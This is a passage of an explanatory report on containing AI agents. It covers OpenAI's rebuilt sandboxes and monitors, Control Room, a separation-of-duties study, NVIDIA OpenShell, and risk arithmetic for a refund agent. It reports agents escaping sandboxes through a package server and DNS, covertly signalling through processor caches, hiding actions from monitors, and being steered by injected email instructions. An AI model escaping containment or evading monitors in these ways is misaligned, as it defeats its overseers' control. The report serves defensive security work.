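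The August plan applies the same idea more widely. Risky workloads get two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and another across the group of servers it runs on. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. The aim, stated in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that compromising one workload or service should not be enough to give access to the internet, as compromising Artifactory was in July.

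For detection, OpenAI is adding sensors, decoys and regular attacks by its own models. It is also expanding a system in which AI monitors examine a model's written reasoning and its actions. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If it reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

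That rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. It may matter more than the better sensors, if staff follow it even for important training runs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate, and the June alert had come two weeks before the breach without preventing it. The plan also sets out who may pause an activity and who approves its restart, which could prevent another quick return to testing like the one on 7 July.

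Part of the plan is to change the models' training, including by discouraging unauthorised access more strongly. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A model less inclined to attack the systems around it would be a useful layer because that protection doesn't depend on any server. But OpenAI can't rely on it too heavily when it deliberately tests models that haven't finished their safety training.

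### Progress by December 2026

In mid-August, the rebuilding was still holding up a significant share of the work on Astra, OpenAI's next major model, which could not resume until it moved to the stricter environment. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, cites one source as saying that OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work that month.

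By September OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages and applications. On 20 September a model in training got out of it through a configuration error in DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. Like Artifactory in the July incident, DNS was a supporting service that became a way around the network controls. Sandboxed programs routinely use both services, and both can pass requests to the outside.

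The outcome was much better this time. Although prevention failed, detection still worked, and staff stopped the work. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says that the AI monitor detected the connection. The company then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack the environment. Its findings included ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It now counts such attacks as part of the evidence it needs before frontier training can proceed, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

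The attacking agents also communicated without any shared server. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that they altered data in a processor's cache and timed how long it took to load. Removing Artifactory could not prevent this, because programs in separate virtual machines may still share a processor. OpenAI's response included new monitoring checks for agents that try to collaborate. Giving every agent its own processor would separate them more firmly but would presumably be very expensive.

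OpenAI's overall conclusion, which The Tribune also quotes, was that the attacking agents had found no easy way onto the internet that they could also have hidden from its monitors. Agents might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, so the design relies heavily on the monitors.

The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this as of 22 October.

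In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the software that runs a model checks with Control Room that a job still has permission to run. If a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions to avoid checking every time.

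Control Room fills a gap in the July defences because it works even if agents have taken over their sandbox and the surrounding network. An agent can't choose another step without output from its model, but programs it has already started may keep running, so responders still need to find and remove them.

The Insider reports that Control Room blocks all requests to the models if it fails, whereas METR's dashboard let everyone in when its sign-in check broke. OpenAI had applied this blocking rule to frontier research by the time of the announcement and planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule doesn't help if an attacker can make Control Room approve a job that it should refuse. The sandbox and network limits would still apply, as long as the attacker could not change them through the same system. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures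 for how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by mid-November OpenAI was describing several boundaries around frontier training, including restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and separate network and cloud limits. The main structural changes therefore appear to be in place, though the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own statements. It is less clear how well OpenAI controls later changes to them. Reuters' sources, cited by Mediafax, said researchers often modified some internal testing tools without rigorously checking the security of each change. OpenAI says it regularly reviews its internal tools, and in November it announced a partnership with outside testers and larger rewards for people who report flaws. The September escape began with a configuration error, so an unchecked change could reopen a route that the rebuilding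 had closed.

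## Dividing authority among separate components

Accountants have long practiced separation of duties, under which the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. A thief or a careless employee then has to get past a second person, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock. CB4A follows this rule by separating the decision to grant access from the delivery of a credential. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a version for agents that run commands on a computer and measured how much it helped. Jing, an independent researcher, has submitted the paper to the IEEE, so the results may not have passed peer review yet.

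### One action through four roles

Jing's design has a planner, a policy gate, a privileged executor and an independent auditor. Suppose the refund agent, acting as the planner, writes a short script to clear old order exports out of its working folder. It then submits the script to the gate.

The gate is ordinary code with a file of 17 rules and no language model. It returns one of three verdicts. ALLOW lets the action proceed, DENY refuses it, and ASK holds it for a person and refuses it if no one responds. Here the verdict is ALLOW. The gate also records a hash of the script, and the hash would change if anyone altered a single byte of the script.

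The executor has the privileges to run the script. It recomputes the hash, confirms that it matches the approved one, and checks that the approval is unused. It then marks the approval as used and runs the script. Each step goes into a ledger, a log that accepts only additions. The auditor reads the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, such as an approved action with no recorded result.

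An agent can also submit a structured intent, which is a form with an operation from a fixed list, a full file path and a few other values. The gate then doesn't have to interpret shell commands, where an attacker can refer to the same file in many ways. For example, Windows accepts PROGRA~1 as a short name for the Program Files folder, so a rule that searches for the full name would miss a command that uses the short one.

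### The test

Jing wrote 313 cases and fixed them before testing any version of the system.

| Type of case | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate work | 54 | Editing a file in the workspace |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Deleting a protected file |
| Disguised dangerous operations | 122 | Reaching a protected file by its short Windows name |
| Tampering with approvals | 31 | Changing a script after its approval |
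| Faults | 32 | A missing policy file |

Jing assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent but could not alter the gate, its rules or the ledger. The eight versions ranged from direct execution with no checks to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox, and the main results cover six of them. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so the attack figures for most versions cover the other 117.

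| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Structured intents only | 22.2% of 18 attacks | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with the executor checking the script's hash | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same design in a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

With no checks, 115 attacks succeeded. The text gate reduced that number to 51, all four roles reduced it to 36, and it fell to nine once Jing added the sandbox. A company that copied the four roles without the sandbox would still be exposed to almost a third of these attacks.

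Jing calculated the 7.7% from assumptions about how the sandbox would behave, so it is less reliable than it looks. When Jing ran 94 of the commands in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates match mostly by luck, because under the assumptions only 3.0% of the same 66 commands would have had an effect, and none of the five that did were among them. Three of the five only deleted files inside the workspace, but one deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented.

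Comparing results with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence. Of 88 commands, 45 ran only when it was off, and none ran only when it was on.

Jing also counts every ASK verdict as if the action had gone ahead, in case the agent can approve its own requests, so an attentive person might have stopped some of the attacks it counts as successful. Counted the same way, the sandboxed design permitted 23.0% on a separate measure that appears to cover the 74 openly dangerous operations. The design therefore relies on a person to catch some obvious dangers as well as disguised ones.

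Jing tested instructions alone as an alternative. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received a prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, then judged 150 of the cases five times each. By majority answer, the models permitted between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attacks. Each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

That comparison is harsh on the models, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission even though a model that asked was following the prompt. This is fair for an agent running overnight with nobody to answer, but the models would have looked better with a person present. The inconsistent answers are a problem either way, since an attacker can try again.

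### Blocked work and delay

The sandboxed design blocked six of the 54 legitimate tasks. Jing first counted 11, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed.

The gate itself blocked none. Jing traces the six failures to a mismatch between the gate's rules, which allowed writing to the workspace and the temporary folder, and the sandbox's, which allowed writing only to the session's working directory. An agent could get approval for a task and then fail to carry it out. Jing recommends aligning the two lists of allowed locations. That would fix these failures, but if both controls copy one list, neither control will catch a mistake in it.

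A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds when the ledger was empty. Checks slowed as the ledger grew because the gate searched the whole file. At 50,000 lines, which a few hundred decisions a day would produce within a month or two, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing changed the search to start from the end, which cut this to under a millisecond. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, and an attacker could slow the gate by repeatedly forcing such searches. These times exclude the wait for a person to answer an ASK request.

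### Why each approval covers one exact file, once

In Jing's first version, an approval covered the request but not the contents of the script. An agent could get approval for a script that deleted old exports, replace the contents with commands that deleted current orders, and run it under the original approval. Jing tried seven variants of this swap on a decoy file, and two deleted the file. After Jing tied the approval to the script's exact bytes, none of the seven ran.

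Having the executor recheck the hash just before running the script raised the share of the 31 tampering cases that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but three still got through.

A later version blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an approval. If the same flaw affected refunds, a reviewer who approved one £40 refund for a kettle might have authorised repeated £40 refunds. Making approvals single-use raised the block rate to 100%. The executor records the use itself, because if a separate program did this and failed, the approval would remain valid.

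Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. In another bug, an undefined variable caused an error that the gate treated as a denial. The gate therefore rejected every request of two kinds, which made the system look stricter when part of it was broken.

Approving a script's exact bytes doesn't determine everything the script will do. If it runs a standard clean-up command, the result may depend on a second file that the agent can change after the approval, as in Wu and colleagues' example of the build command. The approval would have to cover that file too. Refunds are easier, because an approval tied to the order, the amount and the recipient covers nearly everything that matters. But if the approval works only once and Stripe's reply gets lost, the shop needs a way to repeat the request without paying twice or going back to the reviewer.

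### One computer, one policy file, one ledger

All of Jing's experiments ran on one Windows 11 computer. Only the sandbox kept the agent from writing to the gate, the policy file and the ledger. An agent that escaped could have rewritten the rules and then obtained a valid approval for any action. The other roles therefore depended on the sandbox, which also stopped 27 extra attacks.

This danger arose in Jing's own testing. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the drive that held the workspace, so attacks on the live system could have destroyed the gate. Jing therefore ran them against a copy. Even so, during an early run with the sandbox off, two commands reached the live system through a Windows network share and deleted a protected file. Jing discovered the deletion through a check run after each case and restored the file.

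Jing stores hashes of the gate and the policy file where the agent can't write, so that someone can detect a change, but an altered gate may approve something before anyone detects it. The auditor also depends on the ledger that the other roles write, and it can't report an action missing from that ledger. In early tests with eight programs writing at once, 31.3% of the records disappeared. Jing fixed this with a file lock, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

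For stronger separation, the shop could run the gate on a second computer, give a different administrator control of its rules, and copy the ledger to a third system that neither administrator can edit. It should also avoid using one agent to approve another's requests. If both agents read the same customer's email, one injected instruction might influence both. Jing cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can defeat separation of duties by routing approvals through each other, though the experiment didn't test this.

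### Encryption keys that the customer holds

Separate computers help less if one company runs them all, as a hosted broker does. Customer-held encryption keys divide the power to read a credential between the broker and its customer.

Brokers can use the same two levels of encryption as agentgateway, with the customer holding the master key. If such a broker stores the shop's Gmail token, a key service in the shop's own cloud account has to decrypt the token's data key before the broker can read the token and call Gmail.

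Someone who copies the broker's database, or finds an old backup of it, gets nothing readable. To read a customer's tokens, they would also have to break into that customer's key service.

An attacker who controls the running broker can still send the decryption requests the broker would send, and gets a working token if the shop's service answers. The shop may be able to detect this from the number of requests. An agent that checks the mailbox every ten minutes needs about six decryptions an hour, so sixty in a minute should raise an alert.

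The shop can also disable its key after a breach, without waiting for the broker to act. But if the broker keeps data keys in memory to save time, this won't take full effect until the broker discards those copies. The shop can avoid that problem by decrypting only in a proxy it runs itself, an option Composio now offers, but it then has to protect the proxy.

### Two signers out of three

Even with customer-held keys, a complete, readable token exists in one place each time an agent uses it. Threshold signing avoids this, but only for private keys that sign messages, like the ones CB4A's agents use to sign requests. In a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a share of the private key, and any k of them can produce a valid signature together without assembling the key.

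Suppose the shop also pays some refunds in a digital currency and chooses a 2-of-3 scheme. The agent's server holds share 1, an outside company that checks payments against orders holds share 2, and the finance manager keeps share 3 on an offline device.

The arithmetic can rest on a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point doesn't. Let the private key be 7 and the line be y = 7 + 5x. The shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two give the key:

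- Shares 1 and 2: 2 × 12 − 17 = 7
- Shares 1 and 3: (3 × 12 − 22) ÷ 2 = 7
- Shares 2 and 3: 3 × 17 − 2 × 22 = 7

Someone with only share 1 knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. Lines starting at 3, 8 or any other number can also pass through that point, so the share doesn't reveal the key.

To sign a payment, the parties calculate separately and combine only the results. In a toy scheme, the signature is the key multiplied by the payment's number, so a key of 7 gives payment 3 the signature 7 × 3 = 21. The agent's server calculates 2 × 12 × 3 = 72, the outside company calculates −17 × 3 = −51, and the results add up to 21. Anyone could work backwards to the shares in this example. Real schemes prevent that by using enormous numbers and adding random values.

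An attacker who takes over the agent's server has one share and can't pay anyone. If the manager loses the device, the other two parties can still sign while the shop arranges new shares.

Any two shares are enough to sign a payment, so the agent and the manager could make one that the outside company never saw. The manager therefore has to check each payment before using the device. The outside company also needs its own copy of the orders. Without it, a customer's email containing injected instructions could lead the agent to request an undeserved refund, and the company could sign it. If the shop kept two shares in the same cloud account, an attacker who stole that account's password could sign any payment.

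*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes agents that control a digital wallet's private key or have delegated authority to sign with it. Threshold signing suits this arrangement because the payment network needs only the signature and never receives the key. Each signature covers one payment, so a thief can't use it to change the amount or the recipient. Threshold signing is also worth the trouble because blockchain payments are generally irreversible.

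By contrast, the shop must send an ordinary Stripe key with each request. It could store the key as three shares, but some computer would have to reassemble them before every call, and an attacker on that computer could copy the key. Threshold signing would help only if the service accepted signed requests instead. Some payment systems are moving toward signed requests. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with the payments blockchain Tempo. It lets agents pay as they go with signed vouchers.

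### What NVIDIA moves off the agent's host

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September 2026 and expanded in October, puts one of its controls on separate hardware. Its main software, OpenShell, is open source. NVIDIA (2026) says that each agent runs in a sandbox, and a supervisor checks the agent's outbound requests and handles its credentials. A gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. A policy prover uses formal logic to check that a policy's permissions stay within a limit the organisation sets.

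According to NVIDIA, the supervisor keeps real credentials outside the agent's workload and adds them to a request only after checking that the policy allows it. The supervisor therefore combines an egress proxy and a credential broker in one component.

The monitor Sentry runs on separate hardware, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 data processing unit, which handles network traffic independently of the host's main processor. According to NVIDIA's launch post (2026), this unit sits on the machine's only path to the model in Vera Rubin systems. An agent that gained full control of the host should still be unable to switch Sentry off. Sentry can cut the agent off from the model, much as OpenAI's Control Room does, and NVIDIA says it can quarantine an agent in milliseconds.

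It is less clear how separate the supervisor is from the agent. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox workload and starts the agent as a restricted process. The October post says the supervisor runs "completely separate to the sandbox". NVIDIA may have changed the design in between. But a program outside the sandbox can still run on the same computer as the agent, and in the May version's local set-up the gateway could also run on the user's workstation. An agent that took over that computer could threaten all three components.

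NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* also describes the gateway as "credential-storing". Because the gateway manages policies too, an attacker who took it over might be able to read the credentials and loosen the rules for every sandbox it serves. Sentry could still intervene if the attacker couldn't change its rules from the same administrator account. The *NVIDIA OpenShell* entry in Agent Security Index, a third-party directory, reports that gateways could start without authentication set up until version 0.1.6, on 27 October.

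The default settings in June 2026 were also fairly permissive. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the proxy checked only the destination and the program making the connection unless the operator turned on inspection of individual requests. With inspection on, the default was an "audit" mode that logged violations but still forwarded the traffic. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to test the rules before enforcing them, which is reasonable as long as the operator later turns on enforcement.

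Approvals in OpenShell also last much longer than Jing's. When an operator approves a new destination, it stays open until someone destroys the sandbox. If the operator approved a connection to Stripe for one refund, the approval would also cover every later connection to Stripe from that sandbox.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes NVIDIA's own test, in which agents spent ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions trying to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This shows one check catching another's mistake, but it happened only once. The proposal was also malformed, so OpenShell might not have caught a well-formed one.

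NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said the company's safety platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. That depends on how OpenAI would have configured it. The agents got out through a package server they had permission to use, and a supervisor whose policy included the same permission would have let them connect. Request-level rules might have blocked the particular calls they made, and Sentry might have detected what they were doing.

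Many OpenShell users won't have Sentry. It is optional, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that it is available only on NVIDIA's own servers and that there are few details so far about how its containment works.

### Objections to dividing authority

For automatic checks, delay is the easiest objection to answer. Jing's gate took milliseconds and used no language model, while the three hosted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. People are much slower and prone to approval fatigue, so the shop should send them only changes to the gate's rules and, as before, large refunds.

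Complexity is a stronger objection. In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026) asks whether companies want such heavy infrastructure. A small shop might misconfigure a gate, a key service and a threshold scheme, and would then be worse off than with a restricted Stripe key and Stripe's own approval rule. That rule already puts the decision with another company and leaves the shop no extra servers to maintain. Dividing authority makes more sense for a broker that holds thousands of customers' tokens.

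More components also mean more code to attack. Testing found four defects in Jing's system, which had only 1,635 lines of Python. But an extra component adds little danger if taking it over gives an attacker little power. An auditor that can read the ledger but holds no credentials is a fairly safe addition, unlike a proxy that stores every key, even if the proxy's purpose is to check the other components. Design review had missed all four defects in Jing's system, which suggests that the code should also be tested with real attacks.

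A design that needs several parties can stop when one of them fails, which makes recovery harder. A gate with a damaged policy file should refuse everything, which is safe but leaves customers waiting for refunds. If the shop loses its encryption key, the broker can't read the shop's tokens, and staff have to sign in to every service again. A 2-of-3 scheme still works after one share is lost, but the same loss in a 3-of-3 scheme would lock the shop out of its wallet.

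A stolen share needs a different response from a lost one. If an attacker steals one share, the parties can create a new set for the same private key and destroy the old ones, so that the stolen share can't be combined with any other. If the attacker has two, new shares don't help, and the shop has to move its money to a new wallet before the attacker takes it. The shop should therefore practise replacing a share. Emergency access should also need two people, because a thief who stole a single emergency password could bypass the whole scheme.

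## A layered design worked through with numbers

Suppose the shop decides to rebuild its refund agent with a sandbox, a credential broker and an approval gate. It wants to know which attacks would still succeed and whether the design really has three layers.

### What six national agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) already contains much of the shop's specification. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced the guidance on 1 May and named the other contributors as the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

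The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading rules out the refund agent, which spends money and reads customer records. The shop could reply that a £40 refund is low-risk, as long as something other than the agent keeps refunds small. Most of the agencies' other requests are about how to impose that kind of limit from outside the agent.

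| What the agencies ask for | The shop's version |
| --- | --- |
| The fewest privileges a task needs | A restricted Stripe key, a read-only mailbox scope and one customer's record at a time |
| Credentials that expire when the job is done | A new session token for each complaint |
| A check on every request | The broker checks each refund, not just the start of the session |
| Human approval for high-impact actions, under rules the agent doesn't set | Staff approve any refund above £500 |
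| Isolation, with no write access to logs | A sandbox, with the logs on another system |

The third row includes an invented example similar to the shop's case. In it, a support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on them. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

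The fourth row matters most for actions that are hard to reverse. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't put that customer back.

The agencies also recommend several overlapping layers to avoid "single points of failure". They warn that an agent system collects API keys and other sensitive data in one place, which attracts attackers. But they want a centralised policy decision point to check every request, and they don't discuss what happens if an attacker takes it over. They don't mention credential brokers. A shop could therefore follow nearly all of this advice and still run everything on a single server.

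### What NIST has published so far

NIST's project on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, including how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict and what can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. They list existing standards that might help, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. That tracking would suit the refund agent because it reads emails from strangers. They don't cover the compromise of a broker.

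Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to these questions. According to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a summary of the comments is available but the draft project description is still to come. (The page now says "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to say "AI".) In NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, two of the project's staff warn against static keys and against asking people for approval too often. They compare the excessive requests to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which the attacker sends so many login prompts to someone's phone that the person eventually approves one.

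NIST comes closest to discussing a captured broker in a December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* advises US federal agencies and their cloud providers on systems that issue digitally signed tokens. An attacker who steals the signing key can forge tokens and gain "virtually unfettered access to connected systems". Galluzzo told Fierce Network that such attacks are also much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*).

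Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last no more than an hour. Each signing key should cover as few customers as is reasonable, so that a stolen key can't be used against the others. A cloud provider should replace a key at least every 30 days if it covers many customers, and at least every three months if it covers only one. An organisation that runs its own system can keep a key for a year. Any system with moderate or higher risk should hold its signing keys in protected hardware.

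Protected hardware stops an attacker from copying the key, but an attacker who controls the broker can still use the hardware to sign tokens. It also doesn't protect the shop's Stripe key, which the broker has to send to Stripe. The draft is therefore more useful to a broker that issues its own tokens than to one that stores other companies' keys.

### Three attacks on the design

In the shop's first version, everything runs on one server. The agent works in a sandbox that can reach only the broker and the model provider. The broker is a proxy that holds the Stripe key, the database password and the Gmail tokens. Without approval, it allows refunds of up to £500 each and £1,000 a day in total. The approval gate is a small program that shows larger refunds to a member of staff.

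The broker also allows a refund only for the order the complaint is about. Ordinary code has to match the email to the order before the agent reads the email. If the agent supplied the order number, an injected instruction could change it.

| Attack | Sandbox | Broker's limits | Approval gate | What the attacker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injected refund | Lets the request through | Refuse every order but one | Not triggered below £500 | One undeserved refund per complaint, up to £1,000 a day |
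| Stolen session token | Doesn't restrict the thief | Still apply | Still applies | Similar refunds, for up to an hour |
| Captured broker | Doesn't restrict the broker | The attacker removes them | The attacker marks refunds as approved | Every stored credential |

In the first attack, the customer with the working kettle asks for refunds on every order since January but gets only £40. Each control applied its rules correctly, but the refund still shouldn't have happened. A group of customers could repeat the trick up to the daily limit. If the shop reviews its refunds once a week, it could lose £7,000 before anyone notices.

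In the second attack, an outsider reads the agent's session token in a log. The token doesn't work at Stripe, because only the broker accepts it. If the broker takes connections only from the shop's private network, the outsider can't use the token. An intruder already on that network could use it until it expired, within the broker's limits. Binding the token to a private key, as CB4A does with DPoP, would stop this intruder too, unless they had also copied the key.

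A captured broker is much worse, because it gives the attacker every credential and control of the gate. Having Stripe enforce the approval rule helps with large refunds. Assume the shop can set that rule to apply above £500. The attacker then needs a reviewer's approval for a £600 refund but can keep issuing £499 refunds, because only the broker was enforcing the daily total. The shop should therefore keep the daily total somewhere the broker can't change it. Stripe's rule doesn't protect the customer list, which the attacker can read with the database password.

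### Minimal cut sets

Safety engineers can find weaknesses like this one before an attacker does by starting with a particular loss and listing the combinations of failures that would cause it. Each combination is called a cut set. A cut set is minimal if removing any one of its failures would prevent the loss.

All three of the shop's controls could stop the theft of the customer list. Suppose an injected email tells the agent to copy the list to an outside website. The broker should refuse to look up anyone but the customer who complained. The gate should hold any bulk export until a member of staff approves it. The sandbox's network filter should block the website.

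Let B, G and F stand for failures of the broker's limit, the gate and the filter, and let H stand for the takeover of the host, the server they all run on. Each control fails if it misses the attack or if the host falls, and the theft succeeds only if all three fail:

(B or H) and (G or H) and (F or H) = H or (B and G and F)

The right-hand side gives two minimal cut sets. One contains B, G and F, as the shop intended, and the other contains only H. Taking over the host and fooling the gate would also work, but that set isn't minimal, because taking over the host is enough.

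A cut set of size one is a single point of compromise, and the shop can find it without estimating any probabilities. Adding a fourth control to the same server turns the cut set of three into a set of four, but H is still a cut set by itself. The shared package server in OpenAI's July incident was in much the same position as H.

The answer depends on the loss. Suppose the shop moves the broker to its own machine and has Stripe enforce the approval rule and the daily total.

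| Loss | What must fail with everything on one server | What must fail after the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refund above £500 | The server | The agent or the broker, and also the reviewer |
| Theft of the customer list | The server | The broker |
| One undeserved £40 refund | The agent | The agent |

The move fixes only the first row. The shop can accept the third, because the loss is small and the daily total limits how often it can happen. The second row is still a problem, because the broker holds the database password. The shop could pass the broker's outbound traffic through a filter on another machine, so an attacker would have to get past both. It could also have the database limit how many records each login can read in an hour.

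The shop should check for shared accounts as well as shared machines. If one administrator's password gives control of the broker, the filter and the database, that password is a cut set of size one.

Cut sets are less useful when harm occurs without any component failing. When PromptArmor got files out of Cowork, the sandbox worked as designed, so a list of component failures might not have included that route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider component-by-component analysis insufficient for this reason. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harm caused by how parts interact.

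### What a shared server does to the odds

The invented probabilities in this example illustrate how much the shared server matters. Suppose that in one attempt to steal the customer list, the filter has a 0.05 probability of missing the attack, the broker's limit has a 0.1 probability and the gate has a 0.2 probability. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

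Now suppose there is a 0.02 chance that the attacker can take over the server. In that case the theft succeeds whatever the controls would have done. In the other 0.98 of cases, the attacker still has to get past all three:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

The risk is now about 21 times as high, and more than 95% of it comes from the server. This is a common-cause failure, so the chance of theft can't fall below 0.02, however many controls the shop adds to that server.

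| Design, with invented figures | Calculation | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent layers | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Three layers on one server | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 | 0.02098 |
| Four layers on one server | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 | 0.0201 |
| Three layers on a server that is half as likely to fall | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.01099 |
| Three layers, with two servers that must both fall | 0.0004 + 0.9996 × 0.001 | 0.0014 |

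The fourth layer in the table misses only one attack in ten, which would be good for most detectors, but on the shared server it reduces the overall risk by about 4%. The same effort spent making the server harder to break into could reduce the risk far more, since halving the chance of a takeover nearly halves the overall risk.

To get the 0.0014 in the last row, the shop would have to run every check on two servers and release data only if both agreed. If it split the controls between the servers instead, an attacker who compromised one would face only the controls on the other. The 0.001 doesn't shrink even with every check duplicated, because both copies would use the same rules and an attack that got past one would get past the other.

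Spreading the controls across two servers is cheaper and still helps. Suppose the filter runs on its own server and also covers the broker's traffic, while the broker and the gate share the other.

| Which server falls | Chance of this | Chance the remaining controls miss | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.9604 | 0.001 | 0.00096 |
| Only the broker and gate's | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 0.00098 |
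| Only the filter's | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.00039 |
| Both | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0004 |

The total is about 0.0027, roughly an eighth of the risk with one server. If the gate had its own server instead, and the filter shared one with the broker, the total would be about 0.0054. The gate is the weakest of the three controls, so it is the worst one to leave as the only defence.

These results also assume that the chance of an attacker taking over one server is independent of the chance of taking over the other. Suppose a quarter of the attackers who can take over one server can take over the other in the same way, perhaps because both accept the same administrator's password. The chance of an attacker taking over both then rises from 0.0004 to 0.005, and the risk for the design in which an attacker must take over both rises from 0.0014 to about 0.006.

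Controls can also fail together even when they don't share a server. An attack that looks harmless to one check often looks harmless to the next, as with the dangerous commands that got past both auto mode's classifier and Anthropic's testers. The shop should therefore ask how often the gate misses the attacks that reach it, not how often it misses attacks in general. If the gate misses 0.6 of the attacks that reach it instead of 0.2, the chance that all three layers miss rises from 0.001 to 0.003.

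### One broker or a thousand separate keys

Defenders of brokers usually argue that having one broker hold everyone's keys is better than the alternative, despite the serious drawbacks of sharing a server. Infisical's *Credential Brokering 101* argues that without a broker, every agent holds a secret that an attacker could extract. Older tools for storing secrets hand them to the program that needs them, on the assumption that nobody can trick the program into revealing them, but an agent can be tricked. With a broker, Infisical says, the blast radius shrinks from "every agent" to "the broker".

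Whether this is an improvement depends on the numbers. The following example, again with invented figures, compares three designs for a company with 1,000 agents. In the first, each agent holds one secret and has a 1% chance of losing it in a year. In the second, one broker holds all 1,000 secrets and has a 0.1% chance of a breach that exposes them all. In the third, the secrets are split among ten brokers, each with the same 0.1% chance of a breach.

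| | 1,000 agents with a secret each | One broker | Ten brokers with 100 secrets each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of secrets lost in a year | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing any | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | About 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.1% | Almost zero |

With the single broker, the company loses a tenth as many secrets on average. But each year it has a 0.1% chance of losing all of them at once, a risk it hardly faced before, and otherwise it loses none.

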